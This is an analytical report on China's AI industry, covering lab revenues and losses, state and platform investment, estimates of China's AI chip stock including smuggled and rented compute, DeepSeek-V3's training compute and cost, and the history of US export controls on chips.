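The prospectuses of Z.ai and MiniMax showed that both labs spent far more than they earned. Z.ai lost about 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million. MiniMax reported a loss of $512 million for the first nine months of 2025 on revenue of $53 million, but that loss overstates the cash it used. As MiniMax became more valuable, so did the preferred shares its early investors held, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Excluding the increase and some smaller items, MiniMax lost about $186 million.

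In 2025 Z.ai earned 73.7% of its revenue by installing models on the premises of customers such as government agencies, state companies and banks. That share fell to 13.5% in the first half of 2026 as Z.ai moved towards selling model access online, because each installation needed costly support. Its annual recurring revenue (ARR) rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August. ARR is a recent month's subscription or usage revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a company growing this fast it is far higher than any revenue yet recorded in its accounts.

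Growth has not brought high margins. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering its services, was about 26%, and MiniMax's was about 18%. Rhodium estimates Anthropic's at 65%. These margins exclude the cost of training the next model.

Share prices are very high relative to revenue. Fortune (2026) reports that Z.ai's market value at times passed HK$1 trillion ($127.6 billion), about 1,200 times its 2025 revenue of $106 million. A high share price lets a loss-making lab raise a lot of money by issuing few new shares, but relying on share sales also makes its training budget depend on the stock market.

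### Moonshot's rising valuation

Moonshot's funding is harder to trace because the lab is private and much of its venture money has come through a company abroad. The press reported a $500 million round in December 2025 that valued it at a little over $4 billion. Jiang put its valuation at $30 billion in June 2026, and Rhodium put it at $50 billion in August. No public filing supports these valuations.

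Moonshot added a Beijing AI fund, a fund under Shanghai's state-owned Guosheng Group, and China Mobile as investors in May, according to China Daily. WireScreen found no government body on Moonshot's direct register in August, which is consistent with that report because WireScreen counts state enterprises and guidance funds separately from government bodies. Reports put Alibaba's stake in Moonshot anywhere from the mid-teens to 36%.

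### What the platform companies spend

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can outspend any start-up. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan for 2026, and the company has since raised that figure.

In *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about double the 2025 figure. The total probably mixes company guidance with Rhodium's own estimates. Rhodium says it surveyed 13 publicly listed firms, but the firms it names include Huawei, which is unlisted, and exclude ByteDance, whose raised spending plan Rhodium calls the largest contributor to the year's growth.

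Tencent reported capital spending of 59 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026. It also reported about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, which it booked under operating cash flow, so an analyst who looked only at capital spending would miss nearly half of the combined total.

The spending has used up the companies' spare cash. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left after investment in 2025, and were 16 billion short in the first half of 2026. American platform companies have responded to a similar squeeze largely by issuing bonds, while Chinese ones rely more on bank loans and equity. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects finance to limit China's AI build-out more than chips will in the long run, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). The labs' revenue covers less than 8% of this year's spending.

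### What customers pay

An Epoch AI report of 6 October 2026 compared the annualised AI revenue of six Chinese companies with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, using company disclosures, usage data and press reports. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, gives the figures: ByteDance about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion. These total $11 billion, about a tenth of the two American labs' combined $105 billion.

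Rhodium reached nearly the same total, $10.7 billion, for seven companies. Several of the individual figures are identical and probably share sources, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. The figures for DeepSeek differ by a factor of two. *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (China Money Network, 2026) gives Rhodium's as $500 million.

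Epoch AI divides the Chinese labs' revenue into five streams. One is consumer apps, which have many users, few of whom pay. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. MiniMax's apps averaged 27.6 million in the first nine months of 2025. Of those users, 6% paid, and the apps' gross margin was 4.7%.

The labs also sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model and pay by the token. Open weights make it hard to earn much this way, because any cloud company can offer the same model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026, and within a day 12 rivals were serving it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. After 20 days there were 26 rivals, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai, and Z.ai's share of the traffic had fallen from 88% to 22%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about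 8% of what customers spend on its models.

Custom systems for companies and governments have better margins, about 49% for Z.ai in 2025, but are slow to expand. Licence fees are the newest source of revenue. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model and have annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot is reportedly seeking up to 30% of the related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The licence could be hard to enforce because it is unclear whether American copyright law protects model weights.

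The remaining income stream is indirect, because AI brings business to another part of the company. Alibaba rents out computing power to people running open-weight models. ByteDance's video models make short dramas cheap to produce, and the producers then buy advertising on Douyin to find viewers. At the peak, advertisers promoting AI-made dramas spent about 120 million yuan a day on ByteDance's platforms, according to an industry source.

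Most of this indirect income is missing from the one-tenth figure, because the ByteDance and Alibaba entries mainly cover model access. Alibaba reported $1.8 billion of revenue from AI-related products in the second quarter of 2026. If that were annualised and used in place of Epoch AI's $2.4 billion, the Chinese total would rise to about $16 billion, or 15% of the American total. But this would overstate China's share, because Alibaba's figure includes the kind of cloud revenue that goes to Microsoft or Amazon in the United States.

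### What the state pays

The central government invests in AI mainly through the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which it set up in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Cao (2025) reports in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* that the fund buys shares, mainly in early-stage projects, and gets part of its money from the third phase of the state chip fund. Its stake in DeepSeek used less than 2% of the 60 billion yuan.

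Local governments invest mostly through guidance funds. CSET's *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* describes these as public-private funds that seek financial returns while steering capital into strategic industries. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* traces the money in government venture funds to taxes, land sales, state-owned companies and banks. Local authorities created an average of 238 such funds a year from 2013 to 2018, but 115 a year since then, as the economy slowed and Beijing tightened the rules.

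Government venture funds put 23% of their investment into AI firms, only slightly more than the 21% that private funds did, according to VoxChina's *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. The study counts 1.4 million registered companies as AI firms, so little of this money can have gone to frontier labs. State investors play a larger role in the latest large funding rounds, including those of Moonshot and StepFun.

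Local governments also help lower labs' bills. Cities issue computing vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting chips. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in July 2025. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. If the saving were 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt data centre running at full power would save about 260 million yuan ($39 million) a year. Such help could matter to a small start-up, but it is small compared with 932 billion yuan of infrastructure spending.

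Rhodium estimates that state funds and related institutions supplied about 25% of direct investment in China's AI sector in 2026. It expects further state investment to favour chipmakers over frontier labs.

### Does America really invest 23 times as much?

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* counts $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion. These figures cover money that companies raise from private investors, but not stock market listings, bank loans, subsidies or companies' spending on their own labs. They therefore exclude High-Flyer's funding of DeepSeek, ByteDance's funding of its Seed team and Google's funding of its own lab.

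Adding state investment narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the Index missed all of China's state money in 2025, and the state's share was the 25% that Rhodium estimates for 2026, the Chinese total would be $16.5 billion and the ratio 17 to 1. If the share was 47%, Rhodium's figure for chips and servers, the ratio would be 12 to 1. Both corrections are probably too large. The Index must already include some state money, because a round led by a "private" fund can be partly state-funded. Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* found that government-led funds supplied 41% of the capital in Chinese private equity and venture funds in 2023, and 78% once state-owned enterprises were included.

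| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 (AI Index) | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 23 to 1 |
| With a 25% state share added for China | $285.9bn | $16.5bn | 17 to 1 |
| With a 47% state share added for China | $285.9bn | $23.4bn | 12 to 1 |
| Annualised revenue of leading labs, 2026 (Epoch AI) | $105bn | $11bn | 10 to 1 |
| AI infrastructure spending, 2026 (Rhodium Group) | about $800bn | $139bn | 6 to 1 |

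The Index's figures are also for 2025, and Chinese investment has grown since then. DeepSeek's October round alone was larger than the Index's total for China. Rhodium counted 282 billion yuan ($42 billion) of equity investment in Chinese AI by 21 August 2026, though possibly under a broader definition. American investment has grown too, so the 2026 ratio could still be high.

For the whole industry, the 6 to 1 ratio is the better guide, because infrastructure spending includes spending by the platform companies that the Index largely misses. The Chinese start-ups are further behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The money DeepSeek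 raised in its two rounds would cover about seven months of spending at that rate.

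## Counting China's AI chips and the computing power behind one model

No public record shows how much computing power Chinese companies have bought or rented. Analysts estimate it from sales figures, court cases and guesses about rental deals. One of the most detailed estimates is Aqib Zakaria's from April 2026, in the first of two articles in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Zakaria's median estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), about 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world. Zakaria is confident that the figure is right to within an order of magnitude, but would be "shocked" if it were much more accurate than that.

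The count is a ledger with four lines. Each converts chips into H100e by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Line | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Chip companies' filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | Court cases, press investigations, simulation |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports, sales estimates |
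| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Known data centres, tenders, simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

### Legal imports and the trouble with the H20

Legal imports are the most reliable figure, because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies whose filings show roughly what they sell in China. Zakaria took the unit counts from Epoch AI, whose *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that such counts draw on earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. The A100 count, about 198,000 chips, is the least certain because Nvidia sold the chip worldwide and an analyst has to estimate China's share. Nvidia designed the later A800, H800 and H20 for China to comply with successive export rules, so their sales figures need less guesswork.

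China bought about 1.5 million H20s, three quarters of all the chips on this line. They supply less than half of the line's H100e because the H20 has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. Arithmetic speed is a fair measure of the H20 for training, but a poor one for running a finished model. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 reads about 4.0 terabytes per second and the H100 about 3.35. Measured by memory speed, the H20s would be worth about 1.8 million H100s instead of 224,000. The higher figure is nearly as large as the ledger's H100e total for all the chips inside China.

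The ledger leaves out Chinese orders for Nvidia's more powerful H200, which regulators had not yet cleared in April. Deliveries have since begun, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* in Tom's Hardware, but most of the licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

### Chinese chips

Huawei accounts for 78% of the domestic total. Zakaria counts 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C, together worth about 701,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head adds 70,500 H100e, Cambricon adds 44,000, and seven smaller makers account for the rest. Huawei has sold more chips since. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, which would add nearly 200,000 H100e to Zakaria's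 count.

Foreign factories made part of this "domestic" supply. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC produced about 3 million dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of export restrictions. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The 910B uses one and the 910C two, so the Huawei chips in the ledger needed about 1.9 million dies, and TSMC could in principle have made all of them. The ledger's Huawei line is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories can produce, although the total is unchanged.

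The rated speeds also overstate what the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, but warned that rated speed may not reflect real performance. One reason is the programming tools for Chinese chips, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

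### Smuggled chips and Monte Carlo simulation

Smuggled chips don't appear in published accounts, so Zakaria had to model their number. For 2024, Zakaria used an estimate from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, with a median of about 140,000 chips. For 2025, Zakaria ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which gave a median of 312,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

A Monte Carlo simulation replaces each unknown number with a range of plausible values. The computer draws one value from each range, combines them into a total, and repeats this many times (200,000 in Zakaria's case). The median is the middle result, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

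One way to estimate how many chips are smuggled into China in a year is to multiply the number of dealers there by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI's smuggling model, which follows CNAS on this point, uses about 38 to 150 dealers and about 200 to 12,000 chips each. Values near the middle, such as 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 smuggled chips. The top of both ranges gives 1.8 million, and the bottom gives fewer than 8,000. A simulation that draws from these ranges shows how likely each total is, but only if the ranges are right.

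US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Zakaria raised the lower bound of the estimate to match, which increased the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

### Chips rented abroad

Remote access is the largest part of the estimate and the least reliable. Zakaria simulated it from ranges for the clusters that Chinese companies are known to use abroad, especially ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. The four big American cloud companies would not tell Zakaria how much of their computing power serves Chinese firms. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that no provider is known to share the figure with the US government either.

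Individual deals sometimes become public. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, traced one through the filings of Nscale, a British cloud company with a data centre in Norway. The customer was Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance. Spring accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale's filings for an American listing did not directly mention ByteDance. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the deal provides about 5,000 H100e, so it would take about 200 deals of that size to reach the line's total.

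It seems that labs can use rented chips for large training runs, although Zakaria doubts it because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the building, and the lab only has to send in the training data and collect the finished weights. Fortune (2025) recounts a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models there and take them home. A reader commenting on Zakaria's article thought Chinese rules on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle than the delay.

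The supply of rented chips may be tightening. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners face a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. The black-market price of a rack of B300 chips has reached $2.8 million. If renting gets harder, some demand will probably move to smugglers.

### How wide the range should be

The low and high ends of the total's 90% range are almost exactly the sums of the four lines' low ends and high ends. This makes the range too wide, because all four lines are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the errors were independent, the 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

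A flaw in the H100e conversion would affect every line, so the errors are not fully independent. Zakaria also doesn't subtract burned-out chips, and some of the A100s are now about six years old. The wider range is therefore safer, though it isn't the 90% range Zakaria calls it.

### Working backwards from demand

In the second article of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China would need for the AI work it appears to do. He and Zakaria, who compared results only after finishing, both arrived at 2.8 million H100e.

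Corvino started with inference, the running of finished models. By this estimate, chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, video generation and surveillance together use about 237,000 H100e at any moment. Corvino based the largest item, 50,000 H100e for business customers, on the assumption that Chinese demand is 40% of American demand. Corvino is least confident in the figure of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses.

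Deployed chips are idle part of the time because they have no requests to process, so Corvino divided the 237,000 by 55%, which gives 431,000. Training adds 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are in use at a given moment, and divided 558,000 by 20% to get 2.8 million. The result would be 5.6 million if the share were 10%, and 1.9 million if it were 30%.

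The last step appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. The computing power in use is only about 271,000 H100e, with 237,000 for inference and a year-round average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, about half the published figure. Corvino concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out, and the match with Zakaria's total is weak support for either.

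### Putting in a different smuggling figure

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*, also from April 2026, estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI modelled this total in two ways and blended the results.

One model starts with reported cases of chips diverted from the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100e of allegedly diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI assumes that these cases are about a quarter of all diversion, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also discounts for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100e. The other model multiplies the number of dealers by sales per dealer and gives about 700,000.

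Two cases account for nearly 90% of the 282,000. About 141,000 come from the Supermicro case and another 111,000 from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

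Epoch AI's figure is higher than Zakaria's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, each worth 2.5 H100e. Their chip counts are closer, at 466,000 for Epoch AI and 378,000 for Zakaria. The table shows how the ledger changes with Epoch AI's figures.

| Version of the ledger | Chips inside China (H100e) | Including remote access (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
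| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.8 million | 2.8 million |
| Epoch AI's low smuggling figure (290,000) | 1.7 million | 2.7 million |
| Epoch AI's median (660,000) | 2.0 million | 3.1 million |
| Epoch AI's high figure (1.6 million) | 3.0 million | 4.0 million |
| Epoch AI's median, plus 910C sales to March 2026 | 2.2 million | 3.3 million |

Replacing the median raises the total by only 7%, but it raises the smuggled share of chips inside China from a quarter to a third.

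More recent evidence suggests that smuggling has grown. Nanos, Patel and Sherman say in *No Red Flags* (2026) that their firm's data shows more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly a million H100s, or a smaller number of B200s equivalent to about 2 million H100e. Both figures are well above Epoch AI's median, but the comparison is rough because the 1.5 gigawatts may include chips that arrived in 2026.

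The purchases that researchers can document individually are tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts that went through uncredentialed companies.

### Customs records

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't rely on court cases or reporters. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, so customs records can show where they go next. Epoch AI uses such records and estimates of Chinese production to calculate that about 10% of the AI computing power acquired worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72% in the United States. 蕃新聞, a Taiwanese news site, reports that China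 has about 18% of the chips by number. Its lower share of computing power is consistent with the ledger, in which the average legal or Chinese-made chip has only 0.31 H100e of computing power.

Ten per cent of 20 million is 2 million H100e, which matches the estimate of chips inside China that uses Epoch AI's smuggling median. Zakaria took many unit counts from Epoch AI, which also produced the world total, so this match is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

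An official Chinese figure is a little lower. The commenter on Zakaria's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. An H100 peaks at about one petaFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so this equals about 1.6 million H100e if the officials meant 16-bit, or half that if they meant 8-bit.

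Customs records can also point to smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China's import records for 2024–25 include $3.2 billion of servers from Malaysia that don't appear in Malaysia's export records. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, that sum would buy about 180,000 H100e. The exporter has good reason to hide the chips from Malaysian customs, but the importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs because selling them is legal in China.

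Some of the mismatch may be innocent. Chinese import statistics go by country of origin, so a server assembled in Malaysia but shipped from Singapore would produce the same pattern. The 180,000 also can't simply be added to Epoch AI's estimate, because some of these servers may also appear in the court cases.

### Measuring one data centre from above

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how an analyst can estimate the number of chips in a building without entering it. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds such sites through news reports, company announcements and social media, then buys satellite images of them.

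Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment on the roofs of the Horinger campus. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment limits how much power its servers can draw. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the buildings in the north zone, which have few cooling towers, because AI servers have more than ten times the power density of ordinary ones and so need more cooling. Four buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that these four could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

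Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also uses satellite images to judge whether the buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some of the fans have smears of colour around them, which happens when a fan is spinning because the camera records each colour at a slightly different moment. These signs suggest that one building was running by June 2025, another by May 2026 and a third by August. *Huawei Horinger* projects that the fourth will start in late December 2026, based on a local government notice that construction was complete.

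Racks in the wider Horinger area are about 76% full. At that rate, the three working buildings would be using 170 megawatts. To estimate which chips use that power, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installs chips about four months after selling them. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equal to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

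The power estimate is based on features visible in the images, but the chip count depends on what is in the racks, which no image can confirm. Huawei's documents suggest that the campus uses servers designed for large AI models. The range is wide enough to allow for this uncertainty, which does not change the conclusion. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as the campus. Its roughly 1.1 million H100e exceed the combined computing power of all the Chinese chips in Zakaria's ledger.

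Analysts can also use site studies to check the national count. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts one of them, which ByteDance possibly uses, at 123,000 H100e. If the estimates for Horinger and Bayin Ulanqab are both right, the two sites together hold nearly a quarter of all the Huawei computing power sold by the end of March 2026. The rest must be in many smaller clusters, in sites that analysts have not yet found, or in warehouses.

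### DeepSeek-V3, a model with full disclosure

An analyst needs the developer's own figures to work out how much computing power went into a particular model, because a national chip total doesn't show this. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 is unusually complete.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the smaller number goes into the formula of six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

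6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give an answer 18 times too high.

The other method uses chip time. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours of H800 time, or about 10^10 chip-seconds. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each chip had to average about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second. That is about 33% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10^14. V3 did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and the same average is about 17% of the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. Both percentages are believable for a large training run.

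This check has limits, because DeepSeek supplied both sets of figures. If it had claimed a tenth of the hours, the claim would have been clearly false, because the chips would have had to run faster than their 8-bit peak, but a smaller understatement would go undetected. Corvino assumes that Chinese labs use 1.5 times as much computing as they disclose, since a low number makes them look more efficient and less dependent on restricted chips. At 1.5 times the hours, V3's chips would have run at 22% of their 16-bit peak, which is also possible.

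### What the $5.6 million left out

In its report, DeepSeek multiplied its chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. Many news stories in January 2025 treated this as the cost of building the model, and some treated it as the cost of building the company's AI.

In the report itself, the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments with the model's design and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying chips. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s for about 57 days. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure, though DeepSeek could keep using them afterwards.

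High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had spent more than 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) on two data centres by mid-2022, before the lab existed, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. High-Flyer built the centres partly for trading, so that sum isn't V3's cost either. The $5.6 million is a reasonable price for repeating a run whose design is already known, but it can't be compared with an American lab's yearly budget, which also covers failed runs.

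The run was also small compared with China's stock of chips. The 116,000 H800s in the ledger could have repeated it about once a day if they had all been available. Corvino estimates that all training in China totals 298 million H100e-hours a year, enough for more than 100 runs of V3's size.

### Trying the same on a 2026 model

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so its training took about 6.2 × 10^11 operations per token, nearly three times as many as V3's. The total depends on the number of training tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, from July 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. If K3.1 Pro's token count falls between those two, its main training run took roughly 1.0 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, three to seven times as much as V3's.

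At V3's efficiency, the upper figure works out to about 19 million H800-hours, or 80 days on 10,000 chips. In theory, the chips at Horinger could do that much computing in ten days. The same token counts give 0.6 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for MiniMax's M4, which uses 66 billion parameters per token. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies inside that range, so outsiders can't tell from the parameter count alone whether M4 falls under the stricter European rules.

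These figures are probably too low, because the formula covers only the main training run. In reinforcement learning, each token the model generates while attempting a task adds about two operations per active parameter, before any learning takes place. The further training that turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro also adds to the total.

Estimating the computing power behind a model from its hardware is even harder in 2026. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no indication of what hardware was used for at least 40% of top models. Zhipu was the only notable lab to disclose in its training documents that it used Huawei's Ascend chips, although DeepSeek has reportedly trained on them too.

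Meituan has disclosed more than most labs. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If each chip was as fast as a 910C and ran at 30% of its peak, the cluster could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations a month. If the chips were closer in speed to the 910B, it could perform less than half as many. To estimate the total computation used in training, an analyst would still need to know which chip Meituan used and how long the run lasted.

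## What export controls have done to Chinese labs

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the rules and has changed them often, several times banning a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the previous version. Since 2025 Beijing has also discouraged or blocked purchases of Nvidia chips, including some that Washington allows. Chinese labs have kept releasing strong models, so the effect of the controls is easier to see in the labs' computing capacity than in the quality of their best models.

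### From the A100 to the H20

The October 2022 rule required a licence to export to China any chip that exceeded a limit on arithmetic speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions, so Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800, which kept the full arithmetic speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The rule also restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, which has probably mattered more in the long run.

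DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which have slower links between chips than H100s. According to DeepSeek's V3 report, the lab set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, so 15% of the chip was unavailable for the model's own arithmetic. The lab would have needed to set aside some of those units on H100s too.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and adopted total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H800 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The new limit was 4,800, with a lower limit of 2,400 for many less powerful chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, but its fast memory still made it useful for running trained models.

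In December 2024, BIS required licences for exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, restricted more chipmaking tools and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. The memory rule didn't cover HBM already packaged with a processor, so the H20 stayed legal. Chinese companies had expected the change. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling HBM from Samsung.

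*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes how the Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. By then the Chinese government had become the obstacle to sales. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over alleged security risks in the H20, and the *Financial Times* reported in September that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

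### The H200 and Beijing's import limits

President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Before then, BIS presumed it would refuse licences for such chips. It now reviews applications for buyers in China case by case, provided the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of 36,000 and bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second, exceeds both limits.

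The conditions for export are strict. An American laboratory with no ties to the seller must test samples from each shipment in the United States before export. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China can't meet that last condition, so Nvidia can no longer use this route to export the kind of chip it had designed for China since 2022.

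Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau statement (2026) that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. He also pressed staff to approve them faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in mid-July he told Congress that exports had been minimal, AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports.

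China was holding up many of the deliveries. When BIS issued its rule, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Beijing allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

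Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October and had no current plans to send more. She gave no reason. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, adds that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000.

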